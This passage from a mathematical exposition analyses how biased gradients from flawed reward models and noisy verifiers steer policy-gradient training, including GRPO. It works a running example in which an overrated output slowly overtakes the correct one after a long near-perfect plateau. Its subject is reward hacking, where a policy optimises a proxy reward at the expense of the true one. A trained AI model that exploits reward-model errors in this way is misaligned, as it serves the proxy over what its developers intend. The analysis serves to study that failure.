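The exponents come from bounding how much the loss can vary late in training. The loss values that occur where the gradient is at most twice as long as the bias cover a total length of order ζ for an analytic loss. For a p times differentiable loss, a theorem of Yomdin gives order ζ^q. If the late loss kept swinging over a much longer range, that range would contain a level at which the gradient is everywhere more than twice as long as the bias. The iterates would have to rise through that level repeatedly, but they cannot, because steps there reduce the loss once the noise has averaged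 out. The late loss can therefore swing by at most order ζ^q. Whenever a late gradient has a length G above 2ζ, the loss then falls by at least a constant times G². That fall cannot exceed the swing, so G is at most of order ζ^(q/2).

In the analytic case, Tadić and Doucet's gradient bound is of order √ζ and holds for every sufficiently late iterate. The error floor on the squared gradient has a square root of order ζ, which is smaller for small ζ, but the floor limits only an average over the run, so occasional gradients can still be large.

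These bounds apply only to runs whose iterates eventually stay inside some bounded region. The values of C and ρ depend on that region and on geometric constants of the loss that nobody can compute for a large network, so the theorem shows how the drift scales with the bias but gives no usable number for a particular model.

Tadić and Doucet apply the theorem to policy-gradient learning in a Markov decision process, where each action affects later states and the aim is a low long-run average cost. An accurate gradient estimate multiplies the current cost by a sum over all earlier actions, whose terms measure how strongly each action's log-probability responds to the parameters. This sum varies widely between samples. Researchers usually reduce the variance by multiplying the term for an action i steps back by λ^i, with λ below 1, but this introduces a bias of order 1 − λ. For analytic policies,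 the gradient late in training is at most of order (1 − λ)^(1/2), and the average cost ends within order 1 − λ of a critical value. Raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 divides the bound on the cost's distance from a critical value by 10 and the bound on the gradient by about 3.2. Earlier theory did not even guarantee that the whole sequence of iterates approaches the stationary points as λ goes to 1.

The general theorem also covers the error of a fixed reward model if the iterates stay bounded. That condition is doubtful for an unpenalized softmax policy, because such a policy reaches probability 1 only when score differences are infinite.

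### Flat minima turn a small bias into a long drift

The exponent ρ measures how flat the loss is around its stationary points. For an analytic loss, a Łojasiewicz inequality bounds the distance to the nearest stationary point by a constant times a power of the gradient's length. This power is smaller when the loss is flatter.

The function f(x) = x⁴/4 has slope x³ and a minimum at x = 0. If a constant bias b is added to the slope, noiseless training settles where x³ + b = 0, at a distance of ∛|b| from the minimum. A bias of 0.001 moves the end point by 0.1, a hundred times the size of the bias. Halving that distance requires dividing the bias by eight.

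| Loss | Slope | Drift under bias b | Drift for b = 0.001 | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 | x | b | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
| x⁴/4 | x³ | b^(1/3) | 0.10 | 0.000025 |
| x⁶/6 | x⁵ | b^(1/5) | 0.25 | 0.000042 |

The true gradient at the end has size 0.001 in all three rows, and the loss stays tiny, so someone who tracked only these two would miss most of the movement in the parameters.

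The PL condition fails for x⁴/4 because the squared slope divided by the loss is 4x², which goes to zero at the minimum. *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a weaker condition. The size of the gradient must be at least α(f − f*), where f − f* is the loss gap and α is any continuous, strictly increasing function that starts at zero. If the gradient error never exceeds e, and the step size is small enough for the local curvature, the loss gap ends at or below the value at which α equals 2e. For x⁴/4, α(s) is (4s)^(3/4). With an error of 0.001, the bound on the final distance from the minimum is 0.126, and the actual distance is 0.1.

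General guarantees for many dimensions are much looser. Bolte, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact subgradient methods for semialgebraic functions*, treat losses with kinks, such as those of networks with ReLU activations, to which Tadić and Doucet's theorem does not apply. They also allow small constant step sizes. Their guaranteed drift is of order ε^ρ for a gradient error of size ε, where

ρ = min{ (1 − θ)a / (θ(1 + a)), a }.

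Both exponents on the right describe flatness. The distance to the nearest stationary point is at most a constant times the gradient to the power a, and the gap to the nearest critical value, raised to the power θ, is at most a constant times the gradient. A minimum shaped like x⁴/4 has a = 1/3 and θ = 3/4, which gives ρ = 1/12 instead of the actual 1/3. The proof must allow for an error that changes direction and carries the iterate away between the moments when its gradient is small, which a constant bias in one dimension cannot do.

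### What keeps the iterates bounded

Tadić and Doucet assume in their bounds that the iterates stay bounded. Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar (2017), in *Analysis of gradient descent methods with non-diminishing, bounded errors*, derive boundedness from the behavior of the gradient far from the origin. They evaluate the gradient at cx and divide it by c, for larger and larger c. A bounded error divided by c goes to zero, so only the growth of the true gradient matters. If the flow of this rescaled gradient pulls everything nearby into a bounded set, the iterates stay bounded. For a quadratic μx²/2, the rescaled gradient is again μx, so the iterates stay bounded under a bias of any fixed size.

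By their second theorem, for every distance δ there is an error size ε(δ) such that gradient descent ends within δ of the set of minima, global and local, if the errors stay below ε(δ). In a test on random ten-dimensional quadratics with a constant error vector, the runs did not diverge, and their average final distance from the minimum grew with the length of the vector. The theorem assumes that all chain-recurrent points are minima. Any loss with a saddle point or a local maximum violates this assumption, since every stationary point is chain-recurrent. Neural-network losses generally have saddle points, so the theorem applies to them at most locally.

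*Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations*, from January 2026, adds random noise of bounded variance. It relies on input-to-state stability, a property from control theory that bounds a system's distance from its target by the sum of two terms. The first term depends on the starting point and fades with time. The second depends only on the size of the disturbance and goes to zero as the disturbance does. The quadratic with curvature μ has this property, and its second term is the drift found earlier, the size of the bias divided by μ. The boundedness result covers losses that satisfy the PL condition, have a Lipschitz gradient, and lie between two quadratics around a unique minimizer, and its proof also requires the bias to be sufficiently small.

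If the errors shrink in proportion to the step size, the gradient must still be Lipschitz, but the other conditions on the loss become unnecessary. *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 2000) allows an error of length up to γ_t(a + c‖∇f(x_t)‖) at step t, where γ_t is the step size and a and c are constants. If the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, then either the loss falls without limit, or it converges, the gradient goes to zero, and every limit point of the iterates is stationary. Such an error can raise the loss by an amount of order γ_t² per step, which adds up to a finite total, whereas a constant bias can raise it by an amount of order γ_t, which adds up to an infinite one.

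Gradient errors shrink with the step size when training goes through the examples one at a time and updates the parameters after each. During one pass the parameters move by an amount proportional to the step size, so the gradients are off by a similar amount. A reward model's error doesn't depend on the step size. Even when the errors shrink, the parameters may not settle. For example, the loss e^(−x) has no stationary point, and gradient descent on it brings both the loss and the gradient to zero while x goes to infinity.

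### Biases larger than the slope

The Huber loss is x²/2 between −1 and 1 and |x| − 1/2 outside, so its slope always lies between −1 and 1. A constant bias of 0.9 moves the end point to −0.9, and a bias of 0.99 moves it to −0.99. With a bias of 1.01 there is no end point, because to the left of −1 the true slope is −1 and the estimated slope is 0.01, so every step moves x further left. Ajalloeian and Stich's diverging run has the same cause.

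Just above the threshold, the iterates diverge slowly. At a constant step size of 0.1, x moves by 0.001 per step. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a run that starts at −1 moves only about 0.14 in a million steps and would pass most practical tests of convergence.

Ramaswamy and Bhatnagar's condition correctly excludes the Huber loss, because the loss has a bounded slope, which goes to zero when divided by c, so the rescaled flow does not move. Bolte and colleagues note the same loss of control for |x| when the error exceeds 1. Cui and colleagues' theorem covers losses of this type, but only for errors below half the level at which α flattens out. For the Huber loss, this limit is 0.5, half the true threshold.

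Their main application is the linear quadratic regulator, where the cost grows without limit as the controller approaches instability, but the lower bound on the gradient's size levels off. Policy-gradient learning on this problem is therefore guaranteed to tolerate errors only if they are sufficiently small. *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2023) had shown the same for the continuous flow.

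If the slope approaches zero far from the minimum, the outcome depends on the starting point. On log(1 + x²) with a bias of 0.02, the slope and the bias cancel at x = −0.01 and again at about −100. A run that starts at −50 ends at −0.01, while one that starts at −200 moves left forever.

| Loss | Slope far from the minimum | Effect of a constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| x²/2, x⁴/4 | grows without limit | finite drift for any bias |
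| Huber | levels off at 1 | finite drift below 1, divergence above |
| log(1 + x²) | fades to zero | below 1, finite drift or divergence, depending on the start |

### Biases that remove a minimum

On x⁴/4 − x²/2, the iterates stay bounded under any constant bias if the steps are small enough, but they can settle at the wrong minimum. Suppose x = 1 is the intended solution and training starts there. With a bias b, x comes to rest where x − x³ = b. For positive x, x − x³ is at most 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385, which it reaches at x ≈ 0.577. If the bias is larger than that, the biased problem has no minimum at positive x, and x moves to the negative minimum.

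| Bias b | End point | Distance to nearest stationary point | Distance to x = 1 | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.946 | 0.054 | 0.054 | −0.247 |
| 0.30 | 0.786 | 0.214 | 0.214 | −0.214 |
| 0.38 | 0.630 | 0.370 | 0.370 | −0.159 |
| 0.39 | −1.156 | 0.156 | 2.156 | −0.222 |

Between the last two rows, the bias grows by 0.01 and the end point moves by 1.79. The run with the larger bias ends closer to a stationary point and at a lower loss, but almost six times as far from the intended solution. A bound on the distance to the nearest stationary point cannot reflect this change, because x = −1 and x = 1 are both stationary points.

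The crossing is also easy to miss while it happens. With b = 0.39 and a step size of 0.01, x stays between 0.75 and 0.4 for roughly 2,700 steps, and the estimated slope there falls as low as 0.005. Someone who stopped the run at that stage would think it had converged.

Because the two minima in this example are equally deep, ending in the wrong one adds little to the loss. Adding −0.1x to the loss makes the right-hand minimum deeper than the other by 0.2 and raises the bias needed to remove it to 0.485. With a bias of 0.49, a run that starts at this better minimum ends at −1.156, where the loss is 0.25 above the lowest possible.

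One simulation in *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations* appears to show a related effect. The loss x₁⁴ − x₁² + x₂² + sin x₂ has two minima, at x₁ ≈ ±0.71, and a saddle point between them that is 0.25 higher. The method estimated each gradient from the difference in loss between two points on opposite sides of the current one, along a random direction and at a distance set by λ. With λ at 0.05 and 0.1, the runs ended within 0.007 of the lowest loss. With λ = 1, the run ended 0.2545 above it, close to the height of the saddle. This is probably because such an estimate follows a smoothed version of the loss. With standard normal directions and λ = 1, smoothing turns x₁⁴ − x₁² into x₁⁴ + 5x₁² + 2, which replaces the two minima with a single one at x₁ = 0, where the original loss has its saddle.

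A policy can therefore be near a stationary point but far from the intended one, with regret as large as the reward scale allows. In the three-output example, a policy that gives C a probability of 0.99 and A and B 0.005 each earns an average true reward of 0.008. The gradient of this average with respect to the three scores has a length of about 0.01, so the policy is almost stationary, but its regret is 0.992.

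## How a reward error becomes a gradient bias

So far the gradient bias could be any vector of limited length. A fixed reward model produces a much more specific one. Let V be the policy's average true reward and V̂ its average proxy reward. Since r̂ = r + e, the two differ by

V̂ − V = Σ_y π(y) e(y) = ē,

the average error of the outputs that the policy currently produces. Training follows ∇V̂ instead of ∇V, so the bias is

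b = ∇V̂ − ∇V = ∇ē.

The gradient bias points in the direction that most quickly increases the reward error the policy collects. For a loss f = −V, the sign flips but the length is the same. The bias depends on how quickly ē changes with the parameters, not on how large ē is.

For a softmax policy with one score per output, the policy-gradient rule moves s(y) at the rate π(y)(r̂(y) − V̂) under the proxy, and would move it at the rate π(y)(r(y) − V) under the true reward. The difference is the bias in each score:

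b(y) = π(y) (e(y) − ē).

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for sequences of choices. It implies that when a response is written token by token, an error in the final score biases every token choice in proportion to how much that choice raises the expected error.

In the running example, ē is 0.012 at the reference policy.

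| Output | True gradient | Bias | Proxy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.0858 | −0.0036 | +0.0822 |
| B | −0.0787 | −0.0083 | −0.0869 |
| C | −0.0071 | +0.0119 | +0.0047 |

The bias has length 0.015 and the true gradient has length 0.117, so the bias is relatively small, with a ratio of 0.13. The first steps raise the true reward, but they already move the score of C in the wrong direction.

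### An unbiased method for the proxy objective

Multiplying the proxy reward of a sampled output by ∇log π(y) gives, on average, exactly ∇V̂. Policy-gradient training on a fixed proxy therefore uses gradient estimates that are unbiased for ∇V̂ but biased for ∇V. If the parameters stay bounded and the usual step-size and noise conditions hold, the limit points of training are stationary points of V̂, rather than arbitrary points within some radius of the intended solution.

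A general error floor doesn't account for this structure, and it gives no information here. For a softmax policy with separate scores, the length of the bias is at most S/(2√2), where S is the spread of the error. With S = 1.2 that is 0.42, so the floor on the average squared gradient is 0.18. The same formula applied to the true rewards, whose spread is 1, shows that the squared true gradient never exceeds 0.125, so every policy satisfies the bound.

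The identity also explains why a rising reward curve is weak evidence that V has improved. A rise in V̂ is the change in V plus the change in ē, and the training log contains only the total. A small gradient bias late in training is no better evidence. If the policy always gives the same output, then e(y) = ē for that output and π(y) = 0 for the rest, so the bias is zero whether that output is A or C.

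Practical algorithms modify the gradient. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for RLVR, samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. When rewards are 0 or 1 and groups are large, the division multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of responses that pass. The result is the gradient of 2 arcsin √q, a function that increases with q. GRPO therefore changes the shape of the objective, but it still optimizes one that depends only on the proxy.

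### Reward errors that do no harm

If e is the same for all outputs to a prompt, e(y) − ē is always zero, so the bias is zero too. The constant may differ between prompts, because the policy does not affect which prompts it receives. For example, a reward model that scores every answer to hard questions 2 points too low causes no bias. For random verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO's group baseline removes the false-positive rate, which leaves the signal scaled by J.

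Without a baseline, a constant reward error still adds noise to the gradient estimate. Suppose each step in the running example uses one sampled output and every proxy reward is 5 points too high. At the reference policy, the error adds a random vector with a typical length of 3.3, about 28 times the length of the true gradient. This noise averages to zero over many samples, but slowly.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless without a KL penalty. With r̂ = 3r, the bias is twice as long as the true gradient but points in the same direction. With a KL penalty, the multiplication matters because tripling the reward has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by three.

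A less obvious case arises when a task has many steps and each step can earn reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies potential-based shaping, which adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step, where Φ can be any function of the state. (With discounting, Φ(next state) is multiplied by the discount factor.) Over an episode the terms cancel in pairs, leaving Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). By convention Φ is zero at the end, and the policy cannot influence the first state, so the total is a constant.

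Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem passes through states with potentials 0, 0.4 and 0.9 and then ends. The bonuses are 0.4, 0.5 and −0.9, which add up to zero. If a developer leaves out the last one, every solution that passes through those states receives an extra 0.9, whether or not its answer is correct. The error now depends on which states a solution passes through, so the policy can learn to collect it. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that are not potential-based.

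Shaping can still change the course of learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* studies methods that learn Q-values, which estimate the future reward after each action. For these methods, adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as starting from Q-values based on the potential, so shaping works like a change to the initial estimates.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from positive scaling, any change to the reward that is not potential-based can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. In a particular environment, more changes leave the optimal policies intact. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterize all the changes that do so for a given task. If the task is a single choice, these are the changes after which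 the same outputs still have the highest reward. For example, a proxy reward of 0.9 for C would bias the gradient without changing the best policy.

Regularization removes that tolerance. For policies that maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, Skalse and colleagues find that only two kinds of change to the reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward among an action's possible next states while keeping the average the same, which is irrelevant to text generation because each token leads to exactly one next state. A KL penalty with a fixed reference policy is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a fixed extra reward, so the same result applies. With C at 0.9, the penalized optimum would still give C too much probability.

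Skalse and colleagues also show that if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare all possible complete episodes, unlimited comparisons determine the reward except for shaping that adds the same constant to every episode's total and rewards for steps that can never occur. Neither exception affects training in the same environment. The harmful errors therefore come from the ways real data fall short of that ideal, such as mixed populations, shared rater biases and outputs that nobody compared.

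### Truncated episodes and inaccurate critics

Reinforcement learning has other sources of gradient bias, which papers often discuss together with reward errors. *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) studies two of them. The first is stopping sampling after some number of steps H, which algorithms must do when a task has no fixed end. The second is the use of a critic, a second model that predicts the future reward of each action. Many algorithms use one because sampled reward totals are noisy.

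Truncation resembles a reward error in that its bias is the gradient of a definite function. The plain truncated estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the reward earned in the first H steps, so its bias is minus the gradient of the reward earned after step H. This bias shrinks quickly as H grows. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the omitted reward can be as large as 37 for H = 100 but only 0.004 for H = 1,000.

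A critic's bias need not be the gradient of anything. A task from Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, makes this easy to see. A policy takes two decisions, which succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, each set by its own parameter θ₁ or θ₂ through the function σ. The reward is 1 if both succeed, so the average reward is p₁p₂, and its gradient is

(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂, p₁p₂(1 − p₂)).

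Suppose a critic assigns a value of 0.5 to reaching the second decision, whatever p₂ is. The first component of the update becomes 0.5p₁(1 − p₁), and the second is unchanged. This update is not the gradient of any function. If it were, the derivative of its first component with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to θ₁. Here the first of these derivatives is zero, while the second is p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂), which is positive.

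The mismatch arises because the update weights each decision by how often the current policy reaches it, while the critic's values do not change with the policy. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) expresses the missing part in terms of the critic's residual, the difference between the value it assigns to an action and the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Algorithms can observe this residual, so Wen and colleagues could build methods that estimate the gap and correct for it.

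Nota and Thomas apply the symmetry test to a common shortcut in reinforcement-learning code, which is to omit the discount that the exact formula puts on later decisions. In their example, the shortcut multiplies the first component by the discount factor but not the second, so the update is not a gradient unless the factor is exactly 1, in which case the shortcut changes nothing. An erratum to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2012) reports the same defect in that algorithm's approximate gradient, and that it is therefore unclear whether any stable minima exist.

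Even an update that follows the gradient of some function can lead to the worst policy. In another example from Nota and Thomas, one parameter sets the probability p of the better action in every state. With a discount factor of 0, the shortcut changes the parameter in proportion to −2p(1 − p), so training drives p to 0 and the undiscounted return, 198p − 99, to its minimum of −99. Any continuous update to a single parameter is the gradient of some function, in this case −2p. Training fails here because that function is the wrong objective, and a proxy reward carries the same risk.

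More computation can reduce most of these biases. Mu and Klabjan reach any desired accuracy with longer episodes and more critic training, if the critic can represent the true values. For discounting, *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) bounds the bias by a multiple of 1 minus the discount factor, so a schedule that moves the factor toward 1 removes it. None of this reduces the bias from a reward error, because even with complete episodes and a perfect critic, training follows the gradient of the proxy objective.

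### The bias-to-gradient ratio during training

When a policy chooses between only two outputs, the softmax formula gives

b = ((e₁ − e₂)/(r₁ − r₂)) ∇V.

The bias equals the true gradient multiplied by the error difference divided by the true reward gap, whatever the probabilities are. For A and C, the errors differ by −1.2 and the true rewards by 1, so the bias is −1.2∇V. Training therefore follows −0.2∇V, and every step lowers the true reward. In the relative-bias theorem, m is the square of the ratio between the bias and the true gradient, here 1.44. When the bias opposes the gradient, the training direction reverses once m exceeds 1.

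Random verifier errors have the same effect with any number of outputs. The average verdict is ρ⁺ + Jr, so the bias is −(1 − J)∇V and the ratio is 1 − J. If their errors on MATH-500 are random, the rule checker (J = 0.90) has a ratio of 0.10 and the language-model verifier (J = 0.50) has a ratio of 0.50. The expected gradient reverses direction when J falls below zero. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this boundary for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. In GRPO, the difference in average advantage between good and bad responses is J divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial verdict errors. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

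With three or more outputs and a systematic error, the ratio changes as the policy changes. The next table shows this in the running example, using small noiseless steps on the proxy and no penalty.

| A | B | C | Length of bias | Length of true gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.690 | 0.0100 | 0.0149 | 0.1166 | 0.13 |
| 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.0112 | 0.0163 | 0.1403 | 0.12 |
| 0.894 | 0.099 | 0.0072 | 0.0116 | 0.0551 | 0.21 |
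| 0.987 | 0.010 | 0.0028 | 0.0047 | 0.0082 | 0.58 |
| 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.0019 | 0.0032 | 0.0036 | 0.89 |

All the usual signs are good here. The true reward rises from row to row, C becomes five times rarer, and the bias itself shrinks to about a fifth. The ratio grows anyway, because the true gradient shrinks much faster. Early on, most of that gradient comes from replacing B with A, and the proxy is right about those two. Once B is nearly gone, what remains is mainly the choice between A and C, about which the proxy is wrong. The ratio passes 1 when B is about 0.83 times as likely as C, and it approaches 1.2 as B disappears. (Which output finally wins is a matter for the next section.)

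A small bias at the start of a run can limit the error early in training, but it doesn't guarantee a good result at the end. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy is wrong only about outputs that are improbable at first, an error they class as benign, training on it stays close to training on the true reward for a limited time. The initial probability their theorem allows for those outputs shrinks exponentially with training time, which is the number of steps times the step size. In the running example, the theorem keeps the two policies within a total variation distance of 0.1 (at most 0.1 of the probability in a different place) for 0.28 units of time, during which A's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.31. Reaching the fourth row of the table takes about 150 units. The bound may be pessimistic, but a proof for a whole run would need a different argument.

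Early measurements can also fail to predict the outcome of real training runs. Egashira and colleagues found that the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start of some runs that later collapsed under systematic false positives.

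## Training without a penalty

In the running example, training on the proxy at first makes the correct output A more likely and the overrated output C less likely. If training continues for long enough, C becomes the most likely output. This does not follow from the general theorems, because they assume bounded parameters and the PL condition, and softmax policies satisfy neither.

### Infinite scores and vanishing gradients

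When a run approaches a deterministic policy (one that always gives the same output), its probabilities converge but its score differences grow without limit, so Tadić and Doucet's bounds do not apply.

The gradient also vanishes at every deterministic policy, good or bad, because the favored output's advantage and the other outputs' probabilities all go to zero. The table's last column gives the largest μ for which the PL inequality holds at each policy.

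| Policy (A, B, C) | Length of true gradient | Regret | Largest μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.69, 0.01 | 0.117 | 0.286 | 0.024 |
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.0088 | 0.007 | 0.0055 |
| 0.005, 0.005, 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.992 | 0.00005 |

The last two policies have almost the same gradient length, but one is nearly perfect and the other nearly worthless. Mei and colleagues prove a weaker inequality in place of PL. The gradient component of the best output y* is π(y*) times the regret, so

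‖∇V‖ ≥ π(y*) × regret.

The factor π(y*) cannot be dropped. If the rewards are 5, 4 and 4 and the policy gives the best output a small probability 2ε, the regret is above 1/2 but the gradient's norm is at most 3ε. Close to the best policy, the gradient's norm is also at most a constant times the regret, so its square shrinks faster than the regret. So no single μ above zero works for all policies, and the error floor on the loss, which has μ in its denominator, becomes infinite.

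The softmax function causes this, not the reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) also analyzes policies whose parameters are the probabilities themselves. If no small change can improve such a policy much, it is close to optimal, provided that training covers the situations that matter. At the worst policy in the table, for instance, moving 0.01 of probability from C to A still raises the true reward by 0.01. Language models use softmax, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

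### Why the proxy's best output wins in the end

Despite these problems, Agarwal and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent with a separate score per output converges to the best policy for the reward it maximizes. For a single prompt and small steps, a short calculation shows why. Let w(y) = exp(−s(y)), which is large for unlikely outputs, and let Z be the sum of exp(s(z)) over all outputs. The policy-gradient rule then implies that w(y) changes at the rate (V̂ − r̂(y))/Z. For any two outputs y and z, the difference w(y) − w(z) therefore changes at the rate

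(r̂(z) − r̂(y)) / Z.

The factor 1/Z is the same for every pair, so we can measure training on a clock that advances at the rate 1/Z. On this clock, the difference between any other output's w and the best output's w increases at a constant rate, equal to the gap in their proxy rewards. The clock's reading grows without limit. If it stayed bounded, the differences between the w's would too. The product of the w's is constant, because the policy gradient leaves the sum of the scores unchanged, so Z would also stay bounded. The clock's rate would then stay above some positive number, and its reading would grow without limit, which is a contradiction. The w of every other output therefore grows without limit, and because the product is constant, the best output's w goes to zero and its probability goes to 1.

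Where training ends depends only on the order of the proxy rewards. If C's proxy reward is 0.99, just below A's, training ends at A, where the true reward is 1. If it is 1.01, training ends at C, where the true reward is 0. The spread of the error differs by only 0.02 between the two cases, and the gradient biases are nearly identical early in the run.

The calculation also gives the timing. In the example, w starts at 3.3 for A and 100 for C. C has a proxy reward of 1.2 and closes this gap at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time on the clock. The next table gives the result in ordinary training time.

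| Time | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.690 | 0.010 | 0.714 |
| 150 | 0.987 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.993 |
| 1,130 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 2,830 | 0.988 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| 3,100 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3,400 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.991 | 0.009 |

The policy is nearly perfect and hardly changes for about 2,700 units of time, then collapses within about 300 units. With a step size of 0.1, C overtakes A after roughly 31,000 steps. The time C takes to overtake A grows with the inverse square of its lead over A. At a proxy reward of 1.01, C would need about 1.2 million units.

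According to Mei and colleagues, when there are three outputs with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, the best output's probability can fall only until its ratio to the worst output's probability reaches (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)). For the proxy in the example, this ratio is 0.4/(2 × 0.2) = 1, so C's probability stops falling once B's probability is equally low.

They also prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the gap to the best reward after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the best output's lowest probability during the run. No rate faster than 1/t is possible in general. In the example, c is about 0.0018, so the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for the first 1.5 million steps. With the proxy rewards scaled to fit the theorem, C takes over after about 9,300 steps.

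Such delays can occur even when the rewards are correct. In one of Mei and colleagues' simulations, three outputs had correct rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training came close to the best policy within 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it spent more than 7,000 steps near the output with reward 0.9.

Training with sampled gradients still ends at the output with the highest reward if every output has its own score. According to *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 proof shows this for any constant step size. Lin and colleagues extend the result, under conditions on the rewards and features, to policies whose scores are weighted sums of a limited number of features. Their proof eliminates the suboptimal outputs one at a time.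 The average reward eventually exceeds the reward of each suboptimal output, and from then on that output loses probability on average.

Neural networks share parameters among outputs in more complicated ways, and no comparable guarantee exists for them. Shang and colleagues show that even with linear features, training may never reach the best output if that output's features point away from those of a more common, mediocre output.

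### Why random verifier errors change only the speed

For verifiers that return 0 or 1, Rad and colleagues use this kind of analysis to derive an equation for p, the total probability of wrong answers. They assume that the verifier's errors are random and that GRPO trains in small steps with large groups. The average verdict is then q = 1 − ρ⁻ − Jp, with standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). After GRPO's normalization, the average advantage is Jp/σ for a correct answer and −J(1 − p)/σ for a wrong one.

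Let u_i be the share of the correct probability that belongs to correct answer i, and v_j the share of the wrong probability that belongs to wrong answer j. By the policy-gradient rule, the score of correct answer i rises at the rate p(1 − p)u_i J/σ, and the score of wrong answer j falls at the rate p(1 − p)v_j J/σ. The log-odds of a wrong answer, log(p/(1 − p)), change by the share-weighted average change of the wrong scores minus that of the correct scores. Multiplying by p(1 − p) converts this into a rate for p itself:

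dp/dt = −(J/σ) [p(1 − p)]² (Σ u_i² + Σ v_j²).

Every factor except J is positive. If J is above zero, p falls toward 0 from any starting point between 0 and 1. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, p rises toward 1.

The average verdict, ρ⁺ + Jr, is still higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones when J is above zero. Without GRPO's normalization, the policy follows the same path as with perfect verdicts, but at J times the speed, so J = 0.5 doubles the training time. For a single prompt, GRPO's division by σ changes the speed but not the path.

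The starting policy determines which correct answer ends up with all the probability. The difference in w between two equally rewarded answers stays constant. As the w of the most likely correct answer goes to zero, the w's of the other correct answers stay a fixed amount above it, so the probabilities of those answers fall to zero. The w's of the wrong answers grow without limit while their differences stay fixed, so the probabilities of the wrong answers become equal as they approach zero. Rad and colleagues derive both effects from their equations and call the loss of the other correct answers diversity collapse.

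In the Python experiment, the model trained on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty and five runs per setting. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
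| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning fits the equation, but as Rad and colleagues acknowledge, the runs are too short to test whether all settings with positive J eventually reach the same accuracy. A setting with lower accuracy after a fixed number of steps could be learning more slowly or heading toward a lower final accuracy.

The speeds fit the theory less well. At J = −0.1, the log-odds of solving a problem fell by about 4.5, while perfect verdicts (J = 1) raised them by only 0.6, although J was ten times as far from zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model writes longer responses, which the software cuts off and scores as zero, so the effective J falls further.

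The two rows with J = 0.3, which they also cite as support for their late-stage rates, show the opposite order from the one those rates predict. In the theory, p eventually falls like 1/t² if the verifier never rejects correct answers, but only like 1/t if it sometimes does, so p should eventually be lower in the run with false positives. At an accuracy near 13%, early speed matters more. At that accuracy, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the equation predicts learning 2.3 times as fast with false negatives. With groups of eight responses, as in the experiment, this factor shrinks to about 1.25 if all problems are equally hard, which still agrees with the observed order.

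Gupta and Joshi report an exception to the threshold in another group's work. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that J of 0.4. They also note that no equation of this type exists yet for GRPO with errors that depend on the response, so the analysis does not extend to an output like C.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

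Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises. Harmful errors slow the rise or reverse it, benign errors barely affect it, and beneficial errors make the true reward rise faster than it would under training on the true reward itself.

| Error | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poor output rated above the best one | harmful | the proxy's optimum is wrong |
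| Poor output rated above the starting average but below the best, and more common than the best at the start | harmful | the policy stalls at the poor output |
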